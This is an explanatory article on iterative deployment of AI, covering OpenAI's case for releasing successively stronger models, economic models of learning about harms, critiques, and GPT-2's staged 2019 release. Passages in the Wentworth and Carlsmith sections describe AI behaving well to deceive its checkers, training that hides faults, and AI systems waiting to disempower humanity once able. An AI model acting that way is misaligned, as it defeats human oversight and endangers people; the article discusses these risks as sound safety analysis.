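# Iterative Deployment: Releasing AI in Small Steps So That Society Can Adapt

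## What iterative deployment is and what OpenAI claims for it

Iterative deployment is a strategy in which a developer releases a series of increasingly capable AI systems and uses experience with each to prepare for the next. OpenAI, the American company behind ChatGPT, has argued for it at the greatest length. *Statement of Aleksander Mądry, Head of Preparedness, OpenAI* (Mądry, 2023), written for a US Senate forum, defines it as "careful deployment of successively more powerful AI systems" so that the company can learn from the risks and misuse it observes.

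Supporters think a society that has lived with weaker systems will cope better with stronger ones. Critics reply that each release speeds up a race between developers, and that the steps may come too fast for anyone to learn much from them. They add that the worst failures may stay hidden until it is too late to correct them. The legal publication Lawfare called the strategy complex and at times controversial when introducing a discussion of it, *Release Schedules and Iterative Deployment with Open AI's Ziad Reslan* (Frazier and Reslan, 2026).

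### Terms that are easy to confuse

Iterative deployment concerns a sequence of different models. Several other terms describe ways to handle a single model, and a company can use all of them at once.

- Iterative deployment means releasing successive, increasingly capable systems and using experience with each to prepare for the next. OpenAI's run from GPT-3 through ChatGPT to GPT-4 is an example.
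- Staged release means releasing one system in parts over time, by model size, by group of users or by feature. In 2019 OpenAI published GPT-2, a model that generates text, in four sizes over nine months, a process that Solaiman, Brundage and colleagues (2019), in *Release Strategies and the Social Impacts of Language Models*, described.
- Restricted release means giving a model, or its most dangerous functions, only to selected and vetted users. OpenAI gave four research institutions access to GPT-2 for study, under a non-commercial agreement or through a secure interface to the larger versions.
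- Internal deployment means using a model for real work inside the company that built it, before or without public release. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes limited in-house use of a model for long tasks, which exposed kinds of failure that the company's earlier tests had missed.

None of these practices is unique to OpenAI. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) includes release strategy among the ordinary tools of risk management, with options such as staged release to limited groups and access through controlled online services. It treats such measures as layers, so that if one fails, the others may still work.

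Machine-learning researchers also use the phrase in a narrower sense. *Iterative Deployment Improves Planning Skills in LLMs* (2025) uses it for a training loop in which people use a model and keep the outputs they like, and developers train the next model on those outputs. This sense also matters to OpenAI's broader strategy, because a company that learns from its users may also train models on their data.

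### OpenAI's case, 2023 to 2026

*Planning for AGI and beyond*, written by OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, in February 2023, is the earliest of the company's main texts on the subject. It describes AGI, or artificial general intelligence, as AI systems that are generally smarter than humans. Altman worried that if a company built such a system in private and then switched it on, nobody would have practised on anything like it, and a mistake might be impossible to fix. He proposed deploying less powerful versions first and continuing to learn from them, so that there would be fewer situations with "one shot to get it right".

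One of his reasons was that most expert forecasts about AI had been wrong, which made planning without experience very difficult. He put more trust in a tight loop of release, observation and correction. His other reason was that a gradual transition gives people and institutions time to see what is happening, adjust the economy and pass regulation while the stakes are still fairly low.

OpenAI's case for small steps included, from the beginning, an argument for starting early. In *Sam Altman planning for AGI and beyond*, a copy of the text on the Alignment Forum, a discussion site for AI safety researchers, Altman says many at OpenAI thought it safest for AGI to come soon but for progress after it to be slow. One reason was "compute overhang". If developers hold back while the world's computing power grows, whoever finally uses it could make a large advance all at once. Building sooner leaves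 less computing power unused.

Altman wrote that the balance between the benefits and harms of deployment could shift at some point, and that OpenAI would then significantly change its plans for continuous deployment. The harms he had in mind were help to malicious actors, social and economic disruption, and the acceleration of an unsafe race. He did not say what observation would show that the balance had shifted, which leaves the company to judge.

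In the same text, Altman admitted that AI able to speed up its own development could bring major changes surprisingly quickly, and that even a transition with a slow start would probably go fast in its final stages. This is awkward for iterative deployment because those are the stages for which practice would be most useful. His remedy for them was that developers should coordinate to slow down at critical junctures, which is a different policy from releasing and learning.

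OpenAI's *Our approach to AI safety* (April 2023) describes the method in more detail. OpenAI writes that it tests each system before release, but that there is "a limit to what we can learn in a lab" because nobody can predict all the ways people will use or abuse a system. It therefore releases each system to gradually more people and keeps its most capable models on its own servers, where it can monitor for misuse and act on it. OpenAI said it spent more than six months on GPT-4's safety between the end of training and public release, and that later models might need longer.

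Two years later, in early March 2025, OpenAI's *How we think about safety and alignment* gave the strategy something closer to a theory by contrasting two pictures of how AGI might arrive. In a discontinuous world, AI systems solve toy problems until, at some moment, they transform everything. Experience with the earlier systems then teaches little, so a careful developer can only practice for that moment by treating today's systems with far more caution than their power seems to warrant. OpenAI wrote that it had treated GPT-2 this way, but Miles Brundage, the company's former policy lead, accused it of rewriting history, as Nolan (2025) reported in *OpenAI's ex-policy lead accuses the company of 'rewriting' its AI safety history*. In a continuous world, AGI is one point along a series of ever more useful systems, and developers make the next system safe by learning from the current one.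 OpenAI concluded that, on this view, "deployment aids rather than opposes safety".

OpenAI acknowledged that much depends on this contrast. It described the release of ChatGPT as a Rorschach test. People who expected a sudden jump saw a setback for safety, while people who expected steady progress saw a chance to learn. They disagreed about the continuity assumption, the premise that AI capability and its risks grow without large sudden jumps.

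OpenAI said in that text that the strategy was meant to improve understanding of safety and misuse, give society time to adapt, and put the benefits of AI into people's hands. The third aim would be a reason to sell a product even if nobody learned anything from its release. The Decoder's *OpenAI shifts away from sudden AGI breakthrough theory* remarks that the new outlook fits the company's commercial strategy well. This fit doesn't refute OpenAI's argument, but it is a reason to want evidence of learning from somewhere other than the company's statements of intent.

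The 2025 text also allows for restricted release as a fallback. OpenAI said that if risks became unacceptable even relative to the benefits, it would probably test models in secure settings, and might limit them to trusted users or release tools the AI had developed instead of the AI itself.

The latest of the three main statements is also the most confident. In *Our principles*, dated 26 April, Altman (2026) called iterative deployment "one of the most important things we've figured out" and said the discovery came from the company's nervousness over GPT-2, which he now thought misplaced. He placed the strategy under the heading of resilience and emphasized that society at large needs time to contend with each level of AI capability, understand it and integrate it. His examples went well beyond any one company's safeguards. If models make it easier to create a new pathogen, the world needs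 countermeasures that work against any pathogen. If models get better at breaking into computers, defenders must quickly use those models to secure critical infrastructure and open-source software.

Altman added that iterative deployment was only part of OpenAI's safety strategy. The company also had to make safe systems and keep working on technical alignment, which means getting a model's behaviour to match human values, instructions and intent. He foresaw periods when developers, governments and international agencies would have to solve serious problems together before going further. By September he was arguing that safety work had to shift from the deployment of finished models to their development, according to The Free Press Journal's *'We Are Unapologetically On Team Humanity'*. In November, OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future* proposed that developers should pass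 each successive capability threshold only after proving that their safeguards were sufficient.

### Who has to learn

At least three groups have to learn from deployment, and they need different things. Solaiman and colleagues distinguished them in 2019. The nine months of GPT-2's release gave OpenAI time to weigh risks and benefits as the models grew, other researchers a chance to reduce the risk of misuse, and the public time to get used to a world in which it is prudent to distrust more of what one reads.

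The developer has the easiest job, because a company that runs a model on its own servers can see what people ask for, block some of it, and change the model or its rules. But it still sees only part of what happens. With GPT-2, whose published versions anyone could run at home, OpenAI monitored public forums and found some talk of misuse but little sign of anyone carrying it out. Solaiman and colleagues warned that this did not rule out misuse by state-backed groups or sophisticated criminals, who are very hard for outsiders to observe.

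Outside safety researchers need access to a model, and what they can study depends on the kind of access. *The Gradient of Generative AI Release* (Solaiman, 2023) arranges the options on a scale from fully closed to fully open. A hosted model, which users query through a company's website, limits what researchers can study. An API, a connection through which other software can query the model, allows more research while the company keeps track of users. Downloadable weights, the numbers that make up a trained model, allow the most thorough research of the three, but they also let anyone remove the safety controls, and the developer can no longer tell who is using the model or for what. Solaiman also estimated that substantial research on a system's social effects takes weeks or months, and sometimes years.

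Society is the slowest learner and the hardest to define. Bernardi, Mukobi and colleagues (2024) give the most useful account of what its learning would involve in *Societal Adaptation to Advanced AI*. They define adaptation as reducing the expected harm from a given level of diffusion of a given AI capability. This definition takes the capability and its number of users as fixed, and covers what people other than the developer can change.

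Bernardi and colleagues describe a causal chain in which someone develops a capability, it spreads to users, someone uses it in a potentially harmful way, an initial harm follows, and that harm has wider effects. Adaptation can break the chain at any of the last three steps. For example, a criminal might use a language model to write spear-phishing emails, which are tailored to trick a particular employee into giving up access to a company's systems. Avoidance makes the harmful use harder or more expensive, for instance by keeping staff names and contact details out of reach. Defence makes the emails that do arrive less likely to succeed, through staff training, warning tools and tight limits on who can open sensitive files. Remedy limits the damage after a break-in. For instance, the company might have planted false documents on its servers so that a buyer of the stolen files cannot trust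 them.

For any of this to happen, a society has to repeatedly identify and assess the risks, find and assess possible responses, implement the best ones, and measure whether they work. Bernardi and colleagues call the capacity to run this cycle resilience. They recommend that AI companies release their most advanced systems in stages to give society more time to adapt, and note that a limited release is also an opportunity to monitor how people use a system.

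Bernardi and colleagues class staged release as a diffusion intervention, a measure that affects who gets a capability and when, rather than as adaptation. I think this is the most important distinction in the paper for judging OpenAI's claim, because a slow release gives schools, legislatures, hospitals and security teams time to adapt, but they may do nothing with it. The paper points out that societies took decades to act on smoking after people widely understood its dangers. It also warns that AI may raise problems faster than institutions can solve them, and some of the damage may be permanent.

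The developer also doesn't control how long its caution delays a capability, because the delay lasts only until others catch up. Bernardi and colleagues cite an estimate that training GPT-3 took at least $4.6 million of computing in 2020. Two years later the company Mosaic claimed to offer the same performance for a tenth of that. By 2024, 29 organisations had trained 56 models with more computing power than GPT-3.

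### The argument, premise by premise

None of OpenAI's texts sets the argument out in numbered steps. Put together, they seem to need at least these five premises.

1. The steps are small. Each new model goes only a little beyond the last, so that no release brings a danger for which earlier ones gave no preparation. This is the continuity assumption, with one addition. Progress can be perfectly smooth and still very fast, and a steep curve without jumps may carry a long way between two releases. Altman himself pointed to faster improvements between successive models in October 2026, as Mint's *OpenAI CEO Sam Altman says Astra is no existential threat* relates.

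2. Failures show. What is wrong with a system comes to light in use, soon enough and plainly enough for somebody to notice, while the harm is still limited. Bernardi and colleagues observe that the part AI plays in a harm is often indirect and diffuse, far more so than with smoking. A failure that nobody connects to the model teaches nothing.

3. There is time to respond. Between noticing a problem and facing a more capable system, the people who have to act can act. A developer may manage this in days where a legislature needs years.

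4. The release can be reversed. A company can revoke access to a model on its own servers, but it cannot recall weights that people have downloaded. Even a limited release can slip out of its hands: the weights of the image generator Stable Diffusion leaked 12 days after its makers first offered hosted access, Solaiman reports. Withdrawing a model also does nothing about the harm it has already done.

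5. Lessons carry over to the next model. OpenAI's own wording in 2025 was guarded here: insights from earlier models or different training methods are "useful but not definitive" for future ones. More than lessons may carry over, besides. According to *Iterative Deployment Improves Planning Skills in LLMs*, when later models train on what users kept from earlier ones, the users' choices act as a hidden reward that can work against a model's safety training.

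These premises can each hold to different degrees, and a strong one can make up for a weak one. If a company can withdraw a faulty update within hours, it doesn't matter much that legislators need years. Public weights can't be withdrawn, so avoiding harm depends almost entirely on catching the problem before release.

The premises are silent about other companies. That is a serious gap, given that acceleration of an unsafe race was among the harms that Altman said in 2023 could change OpenAI's plans. If a release draws in rivals and investors, more capable systems arrive sooner, and the release eats into the time it was supposed to provide. Any particular release therefore raises five questions:

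1. What did the developer release, and to whom?
2. What did the developer, outside researchers or society learn from it?
3. How long did the learning take?
4. Did the next model make use of the lesson?
5. How did rivals respond?

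## When learning by release works and when it cannot

The problem that iterative deployment tries to solve is much older than language models. David Collingridge, a British scholar of technology policy, described what is now called Collingridge's dilemma in his 1980 book *The Social Control of Technology*. While a technology is new, a society can still change it easily, but nobody knows yet what harm it will do. By the time the harm is plain, businesses and habits have grown up around the technology, and changing it is slow and expensive. Collingridge recommended making choices whose mistakes come to light early and are easy to undo, because he didn't think better forecasting would solve the problem.

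Releasing weak AI systems early is an attempt to learn about the technology while changes are still easy to make. But people build products and routines on a system once they have it, so a release that helps a society learn about the technology may also make it harder to give up. In *The Right Way to Regulate AI* (Gans, 2024), the economist Joshua Gans expects AI to have unintended consequences that are hard to reverse. He would still rather run more small-scale experiments, while people can limit the damage, than pause development.

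### What economists assume about learning

*How Learning About Harms Impacts the Optimal Rate of Artificial Intelligence Adoption* (Gans, 2024) works out the reasoning in a small mathematical model with two periods and a planner, an imaginary decision-maker who cares about everyone's welfare. In each period the planner chooses how widely people use AI, from not at all (0) to everywhere (1). Full use brings a benefit *b*. If AI turns out to be harmful, it also brings damage *d*, which is larger than *b*. The planner at first believes that AI is harmful with probability *μ*.

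Gans's conclusion depends on the assumption that harm comes to light only through use. If AI is harmful, the planner's chance of discovering this after the first period equals the share of the economy that adopted it. Full adoption would therefore show for certain whether AI is harmful.

Suppose first that people can stop using AI whenever they like. Full adoption has an expected payoff of *b* − *μd* in the first period. In the second period the planner carries on if no harm has appeared and stops if it has, which adds *δ*(1 − *μ*)*b*, where *δ* is the weight the planner gives to the future. As an illustration with invented numbers, let *b* be 1, *d* be 3 and *δ* be 0.9. A planner with no prospect of learning would adopt AI only if the probability of harm were below a third. With learning, adoption is worthwhile up to about 49 percent. At 40 percent, for example, the planner expects to lose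 0.2 in the first period and gain 0.54 in the second. (The January 2024 manuscript prints a looser condition, but the payoffs it gives lead to this one.)

Now suppose that adoption cannot be reversed, so the first period's level sets a minimum for the second. With the same payoffs, the chance to learn can then either lower or raise first-period adoption. A planner who puts the probability of harm at 30 percent would adopt fully if there were nothing to learn, but with the chance to learn limits first-period adoption to about 59 percent and waits for more evidence. At 35 percent, a planner who would otherwise refuse AI altogether adopts about 46 percent in order to learn.

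Gans compares this with "lab learning", his term for cases where researchers can discover the harm without anyone adopting the technology. Using AI then has no value as a source of information, so learning can only make waiting more attractive.

| How harm comes to light | If people can go back | If people cannot go back |
|---|---|---|
| Only through use | Learning favours earlier adoption | Optimists adopt less at first; mild pessimists adopt more |
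| In the lab | Learning makes no difference | Optimists adopt less at first; pessimists do not change |

OpenAI places AI in the first row when it says there is a limit to what it can learn in a lab. Gans partly supports this. He thinks laboratory tests work well for things that behave the same way outside the lab, such as drugs and building materials, but less well where people change their behaviour in response, as they might to a new social media algorithm that looks harmless for the first few weeks. But the first row fully supports OpenAI's approach only in the left-hand column. A model on the company's own servers belongs in that column, while published weights and a school system's dependence on a chatbot belong in the right-hand one.

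Whether learning by release works also depends on whether the harm is reversible. In the reversible case, harm stops when adoption stops, so an experiment can cause at most one bad period. A harm that outlasts the use of the technology belongs in the right-hand column, even if the company can easily withdraw the product.

Daron Acemoglu and Todd Lensman, economists at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, make the opposite assumption about learning. In *Regulating Transformative Technologies* (Acemoglu and Lensman, 2024), society learns about the danger as time passes, at a rate that does not depend on how many people use the technology. Each sector of the economy can keep an old technology or switch to a new one whose productivity grows faster. The new technology may turn out to have many harmful uses, which they call a disaster. If it does, every sector that has adopted it suffers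 damage, and some cannot switch back. They assume the damage grows in proportion to the technology's productivity, since more capable AI does more harm when people misuse it.

As long as no disaster occurs, the estimated probability *μ* that one is coming falls at the rate *λμ*(1 − *μ*), where a higher *λ* means that a disaster, if one is coming, would arrive sooner. A sector should switch when the extra output it would gain today exceeds its expected loss, which is the current probability of a disaster times the chance of getting stuck times the cost of being stuck. Sectors where the potential damage is small meet this condition earlier than dangerous ones, so the best path is gradual. It also tends to start slowly and speed up only when society is fairly sure that no disaster is coming.

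Acemoglu and Lensman give a numerical example in which the probability of disaster starts at 20 percent, a disaster that is coming takes 20 years on average to arrive, and a sector using the technology has a 50 percent chance of being unable to switch back. Under their updating rule, the probability of disaster falls to about 8 percent after 20 years without a disaster and to about 3 percent after 40. The economy should take about 40 years to adopt the new technology everywhere if it grows 0.6 percentage points a year faster than the old one, and almost 60 years if it grows 1.8 points faster.

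The result that a better technology should spread more slowly holds only where the potential damage is large. It holds there because faster growth also makes the damage grow faster, and because a short delay gives up little of the benefit when most of it lies in the future. In sectors where the damage would be smaller than the output, faster growth is a reason to adopt sooner.

Private firms won't follow this path on their own, because they bear only part of the damage. They adopt the technology too early and may do so in the wrong order. Acemoglu and Lensman give the example of AI-made disinformation, which could be disastrous for democracy and still profitable for a social media platform. One remedy they examine would let low-risk sectors choose freely but keep the technology out of high-risk sectors until a set date.

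This work concludes that adoption should be gradual, but it does not support iterative deployment, because in its model people learn as time passes, not by adopting the technology. Gradual adoption only keeps most of the economy out of danger in the meantime. The model also describes the use of one technology spreading gradually across sectors, while the technology itself keeps improving regardless. This is quite different from a company offering each new AI model to everyone at once, every few months. Acemoglu and Lensman do say that early adoption might help people learn, and that this could justify trying the technology in a few sectors first, but they leave this for later research.

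Neither of these models allows for a developer who sees the risk differently from everyone else. João Guerreiro, Sergio Rebelo and Pedro Teles have studied that problem in a paper whose conclusion changed between versions. They consider beta testing, in which a developer gives an AI system to a limited group of users before deciding whether to release it generally. Companies normally do this to find out whether a product works, but here the purpose is to measure the harm it does to society.

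In the earlier version, *Regulating Artificial Intelligence* (Guerreiro, Rebelo and Teles, 2023), even a tiny test fully reveals the harm. Requiring a regulator's approval is not enough, because developers still have an incentive to build overly risky systems. Making developers pay for the harm they cause works perfectly if they can pay for all of it. It fails under limited liability, where a company can't lose more than it owns and so has no reason to worry about the worst outcomes. Combining compulsory testing with liability comes close to the best result if testing is cheap.

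The May 2026 version, *Regulating Artificial Intelligence* (Guerreiro, Rebelo and Teles, 2026), assumes that developers are more optimistic than the rest of society and that regulators can't observe what they really believe. Liability now fails even for a company rich enough to pay, because an optimistic developer expects to owe little. A tax on expected harm also fails, because it has to be higher for optimistic developers, who can lower it by pretending to be worried. The best policy has two stages. The regulator either allows release or requires a test on a limited number of users, and then uses the results to approve a wider release or order a withdrawal. In a later model by Gans, however, society chooses between two competing technologies, and liability after the fact outperforms prior restrictions in many scenarios.

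Guerreiro and colleagues quote Altman as saying that the only way to address AI's risks is to "ship product and learn". Their results support him on the value of experiments, but also imply that a developer left to itself will either test on too many people or skip the test, and will sometimes keep a harmful product on the market.

Two of the model's assumptions matter for every real case. The first is about how much people can learn from a small test. In the 2026 version, the chance of learning something useful is (*m*/*κ*)^*α*, where *m* is the number of testers, *κ* is the number that would make learning certain, and *α* is between 0 and 1. With one percent of the necessary testers, the chance is 63 percent if *α* is 0.1, but only 10 percent if *α* is 0.5. Restricted release therefore looks very useful at the lower value and nearly useless at the higher one, and only experience can show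 which is closer to the truth.

The other assumption is that short-run harm equals long-run harm plus random noise that averages out to zero. A short test may then be imprecise, but it is right on average. If a harm builds up over years, an early test will underestimate it every time, and adding more testers won't correct the error.

### Smaller steps do not add time

None of these economic models includes releases that keep arriving whether or not people have finished learning from the last one. A simple calculation with made-up numbers illustrates the difference this makes.

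Suppose that every lesson from a release has the same chance of arriving in any given week, and that the average wait is *L* weeks. If the next release comes after *T* weeks, the share of lessons that arrive before it is 1 − exp(−*T*/*L*).

| Average lag of a lesson | Next release after 52 weeks | After 26 weeks | After 7 weeks |
|---|---|---|---|
| 12 weeks | 99% | 89% | 44% |
| 104 weeks | 39% | 22% | 7% |

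The 12-week lag might represent the time a developer needs to use its own records to find and correct a fault. The 104-week lag might represent the time needed to study how chatbots affect schoolchildren, or to pass a new law. A developer that releases a model every six months could therefore learn most of what it needs from one release before the next, while society learns about a fifth of what it needs.

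The formula overstates how early people learn slow lessons, because it counts a few of them as learned in the first week. In reality, if a harm takes two years to become visible, nobody will know of it after 7, 26 or 52 weeks.

Smaller steps do not by themselves give people more time to adapt, though supporters of iterative deployment often speak as if they did. Suppose AI capability rises by one unit a week. A company that releases once a year takes steps of 52 units and gives people 52 weeks to deal with each. A company that releases every seven weeks takes steps of seven units and gives people seven weeks. Either way, people have one week per unit. A lesson that takes two years to arrive comes two releases late in the first case and about fifteen releases late in the second, but capability has risen by 104 units in both.

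The same holds for the lessons that people have yet to learn. Suppose each week of progress brings one new lesson, so that an annual release carries 52 and a seven-week release carries seven. Under Little's law, a standard result in queueing theory, the average number of customers waiting in a line equals the rate at which they arrive multiplied by the average time they wait. A lag of 12 weeks therefore gives an average backlog of 12 lessons, and a lag of 104 weeks gives 104. Dividing up the releases differently doesn't change this average, so the backlog shrinks only if progress slows or people learn faster.

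The release interval does change how the backlog varies over time. With the same 12-week lag and annual releases, the number of outstanding lessons jumps to about 53 on release day and falls below one before the next release. The developer can build the next model having learned nearly all the lessons from the last one, but that model is a very large step in capability. With releases every seven weeks, each model is only slightly more capable than the last, but the backlog moves between about 16 and 9, so the developer always releases a new model with lessons still outstanding.

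Small steps also make problems easier to fix, because after a minor change engineers have fewer possible causes to search through and less to undo. The public also gets each capability sooner after it first exists. In this example, the average wait is 26 weeks with annual releases and three and a half weeks with releases every seven weeks, so frequent releases give people about five extra months to adapt. They lose that advantage if the releases cause the whole industry to move faster.

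### Failures that stay hidden

The discussion so far has assumed that people eventually learn every lesson. *Worlds Where Iterative Design Fails* (Wentworth, 2022), by the AI alignment researcher John Wentworth, is the best-known essay on what happens when they never learn some of them. In most technical fields, he observes, people try a design, see what goes wrong and fix it. He argues that if this works for AI, humanity probably survives, so the cases that could kill everyone are mostly those in which it fails. He thinks safety researchers should concentrate on those cases.

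This is an argument about where to direct effort. It shows that most of the danger lies in cases where learning by release fails, but not that AI is likely to be one of them. Someone who thinks such cases improbable could accept it and still favour iterative deployment as the default.

Wentworth mentions two familiar ways the loop can fail. AI might become far more capable so suddenly that people have to get the first such system right on the first try, or it might behave well to deceive the people checking it. Most of his essay is about more mundane failures.

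One of them concerns incentives to hide problems. A software executive pays his developers to reduce the number of errors on his dashboard. They soon stop writing code that reports errors, so the dashboard looks better while the customers are no better off. Wentworth believes that reinforcement learning from human feedback works in a similar way. In this method, which AI companies use widely, people judge a model's outputs, and training makes the model more likely to produce what they approved of. This fixes some problems, but it also rewards outputs whose faults people fail to notice, so the remaining faults are harder to see. This can happen even if the model is neither deceptive nor very capable.

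If he is right, this weakens the step from seeing a problem to fixing it, which iterative deployment depends on. It also makes user reports harder to interpret, because they could fall after an update whether the developer removed the faults or only trained the model in a way that made them harder to notice.

People may also not know what to look for. Wentworth imagines asking an AI system to design a cheap fusion generator for his garage. It works, he shares the plans, and the world has clean power. He never thought to ask whether someone could easily turn the generator into a bomb, and nothing in its normal operation would have given him reason to. Asking another AI for advice may not help. He compares this to a medieval lord watching a stranger make gunpowder. If one adviser tells the lord that the powder will explode and another tells him that it gives visions of distant places, he doesn't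 know enough to judge between them, and testing the powder is itself dangerous.

His historical example is leaded petrol, which made engines run more smoothly but caused harm that took a long time to appear. He argues that a test would have had to run for decades, on a large scale, to reveal that harm. Widespread use of the petrol in effect became that test. The example therefore shows a limit of laboratory testing as much as of release. In Gans's terms, the harm showed only through use, but so slowly that a generation had breathed the lead by the time it became clear.

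Wentworth's critics have a reasonable answer to part of this. Iteration can work to different degrees, because feedback varies in speed and clarity, and researchers can sometimes make a hidden problem visible by building a small version of it and testing ways to detect it. This is still iteration, but it happens in a laboratory and doesn't need millions of users. *Worlds Where Iterative Design Succeeds?* (2025) asks whether people could start with a moderately powerful AI that accepts correction in situations resembling its training, and work carefully towards one that accepts correction everywhere. The essay calls itself unsatisfying and says that trying to build a superintelligence this way would be reckless and would probably fail.

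Wentworth also raises few objections to using iterative deployment to deal with ordinary faults. If a chatbot gives bad medical advice, or a trick gets people past a filter, thousands of users will see it within days. Wentworth's cases involve harm that is silent or slow, or whose first clear sign is the catastrophe itself.

### The first try that matters

Before publishing his 2023 plan, Altman showed a draft to Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a Berkeley research group that has long warned of extinction from AI. Soares replied that he didn't think continuous deployment of weak systems would help with the problems he foresaw, which people would get only one chance to solve. He expected sharp changes that would come whether or not companies had released earlier systems. He also suspected that the policy was a rationalization for continuing the enjoyable work of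 making AI more capable.

Soares noted his disagreement without giving a detailed reason to expect a sharp change. His other point doesn't depend on such a change. He thought capabilities research had run so far ahead of safety research that, if capabilities stopped improving immediately, there would still be many years of safety work to do on existing systems. Much of that work would involve looking inside them to understand how they worked. On this view, safety researchers already have enough models to learn from, and releasing another adds to their unfinished work.

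In a 2024 essay on "first critical tries", the philosopher Joe Carlsmith clarifies the idea of a single decisive attempt. Any irreversible disaster trivially happens only once, so he focuses on something more specific, the first moment at which AI systems could disempower humanity if they tried. Before that moment, a misbehaving AI can do damage, but people can recover and learn from it, whereas afterwards safety depends on the systems not trying to disempower humanity.

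Carlsmith distinguishes several ways AI could get into a position to take over. A single AI might be able to do it alone, a group of AI systems might be able to do it by coordinating, or many systems might seek power separately and together leave people with too little control to recover. He thinks it is both possible and worthwhile to make sure that no single AI is ever able to take over alone. He finds it harder to see how people could avoid the situations that involve many AI systems while still using very capable ones throughout the economy.

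In his analysis, even if people have to succeed on the first critical try, they may still be able to learn a great deal beforehand from systems too weak to do lasting damage. Engineers approach crewed spaceflight in the same way. But people can't directly observe beforehand how a system behaves once it is able to take over, because no weaker system is ever in that position. An AI that plans to misbehave only when it could succeed would look the same as a trustworthy one in every earlier test. Iterative deployment could improve people's understanding of how training shapes an AI's goals, which would raise the odds of success. But a long record of harmless behaviour is weak evidence of how an AI will behave when its incentives change.

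Carlsmith's account also suggests that a developer could put off the critical try, without having to predict when it would come, by releasing a more capable model with fewer permissions. Whether a failure is recoverable depends partly on how much access and authority people give the system, and those can rise more slowly than its intelligence.

### Abrupt change and the case for continuity

Zvi Mowshowitz, who writes a widely read newsletter on AI, accepts more of OpenAI's case than Soares does. In *On OpenAI's Safety and Alignment Philosophy*, his reply to the company's 2025 text, he agrees that releasing models, with proper precautions, is helpful on balance for now. But he objects to the assumption that nothing abrupt will happen between one model and the next. He lists GPT-3, GPT-3.5, GPT-4, the reasoning model o1 and the research agent Deep Research as releases that plausibly made something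 new possible. He most fears that existing safety methods will stop working just as a model becomes capable enough for that to matter. He thinks the two will probably coincide, because greater capability is one thing that could make the methods fail.

This can happen even when the underlying progress is gradual. For example, if a task has 100 steps and any mistake ruins the result, an AI that gets each step right 99 percent of the time will succeed about 37 percent of the time, so a person has to supervise it. At 99.9 percent per step, it will succeed about 90 percent of the time, and its owner may decide that the supervisor is no longer worth paying. Mowshowitz makes a related point about work in which AI is not very useful until the last human can leave the process. Accuracy would improve slowly throughout, but the way people used the system would change almost overnight. Someone who had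 studied the system only under human supervision would know little about its effects without supervision.

He adds that growth may be exponential. If the effects keep doubling and people wait to see them before responding, they will respond too late, even without a sudden jump.

Google DeepMind has given one of the more careful defences of continuity. Its 2025 paper on technical AGI safety and security assumes that general AI capability will not make large, sudden jumps as long as the inputs, mainly computing power and research effort, increase gradually. The reasoning from there is the same as OpenAI's, but the paper states the assumption more exactly.

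DeepMind's assumption concerns inputs, not calendar time. The paper allows that AI systems may come to do AI research themselves, which would make inputs, and with them capability, grow much faster. In the earlier example, each step would still be small, but *T* would shrink and *L* would not. The assumption therefore counters the expectation of a sudden leap, which is part of what Soares believes, but it does not mean that a legislature that needs two years to respond will have them.

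Ilya Sutskever, a co-founder of OpenAI and for years its chief scientist, helped found Safe Superintelligence in 2024. The company planned to build a safe superintelligence and sell nothing before it, partly so that commercial pressure would not distract its researchers. But in November 2025 he told the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel that he had come to attach more importance to releasing AI gradually and ahead of time. He argued that people find it very hard to imagine AI much more powerful than anything they have used, and that they need to see it. He expected governments and companies to behave differently once they had seen it. He said that even if his company did go straight to superintelligence, it would release the system in stages.

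His reasons concern what Bernardi and colleagues call adaptation, especially whether people will take the danger seriously enough to prepare for it. They have little to do with finding faults in a product. Private research can't teach this kind of lesson, however good it is. But this is one researcher's opinion, and he offered no evidence that seeing powerful AI makes institutions act in time. His view is also compatible with Soares's worry, since people could become properly alarmed with too few months left to act.

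Mowshowitz attaches two conditions to his support. He prefers what he calls closed iterative deployment, in which the developer keeps control of the model and can withdraw it, and he thinks a developer can be much bolder with a closed model than with an open one. He also writes that the strategy can be great only if developers use it "in part to figure out when to stop". Someone has to decide what would count as a reason to stop, preferably before the release, when less money depends on the answer. Guerreiro and colleagues would give that decision to a regulator, because a developer that is more optimistic than everyone else will see less reason to stop in the same test results.

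## GPT-2 in 2019: release in four sizes over nine months

OpenAI traces its strategy of iterative deployment back to GPT-2, a language model it announced on 14 February 2019. *Better language models and their implications* (2019) explains that OpenAI trained the model to predict the next word in 40 gigabytes of text from 8 million web pages. GPT-2 had 1.5 billion parameters, the numbers that training adjusts, which was more than ten times as many as its predecessor. Given the opening of a news story or an essay, it could continue in the same style for a page or so. On familiar subjects such as Brexit, it did this reasonably well about half the time, though it sometimes made basic errors about the physical world, such as describing fires burning under water.

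OpenAI feared that people would use the model to write misleading news, impersonate others online, fill social media with fake or abusive posts, and automate spam and phishing. It had also found that the model was easy to specialise through further training, called fine-tuning. After some fine-tuning on Amazon reviews, GPT-2 could write reviews with a chosen star rating.

The company therefore withheld the full model, the training data and the training code, and published a much smaller version with a technical paper. It called this decision an experiment and said it was not sure it was right. Nolan recalls that many academic researchers thought the danger was overblown, and that some suspected a publicity stunt because OpenAI had let selected news outlets try a demonstration of the withheld model.

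### The four releases

| Date in 2019 | Parameters | What OpenAI published with the model |
|---|---|---|
| 14 February | 124 million | Technical paper and code for generating text |
| May | 355 million | Sample outputs from all four sizes and a simple detection method |
| 20 August | 774 million | Report on the release so far and a model legal agreement for sharing with researchers |
| 5 November | 1.5 billion | A stronger detector |

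(OpenAI's first posts gave the three smaller sizes as 117, 345 and 762 million.)

The February announcement contained no schedule for releasing the larger versions. OpenAI adopted the term "staged release" only in May, when it "revised its stance", as MIT Technology Review put it. At that point it weighed several factors, including how easily people could get coherent text from each size, how soon others would build something similar, and what signs of misuse had appeared.

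The four research institutions with early access to the larger models each studied a different question. Cornell University measured how readily people believed the text, and a centre on terrorism and extremism at the Middlebury Institute looked at how extremists might use it. The University of Oregon examined the model's biases, and the University of Texas at Austin tested whether fine-tuning made its output harder to detect. OpenAI also watched for misuse of the versions it had already released, and gave other researchers about 250,000 sample texts for each model and setting so that they could build detectors.

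OpenAI could not recall any version of GPT-2 once people had downloaded its weights. If Middlebury had discovered something alarming about the 774-million-parameter model in September, OpenAI could have taken the files off its website, but the downloaded copies would have remained in use. OpenAI could only change its plans for models it had not yet released. In August it said that a partner's findings, or malicious use of the model it had just released, might change its plan for the largest one.

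This puts GPT-2 among the irreversible cases in Gans's model, where even a planner who thinks harm fairly unlikely may start with limited use and wait for evidence. The small first release fits that advice. But evidence can inform a release only if it arrives beforehand, so evidence of a harm that takes years to appear would have come too late for all four releases.

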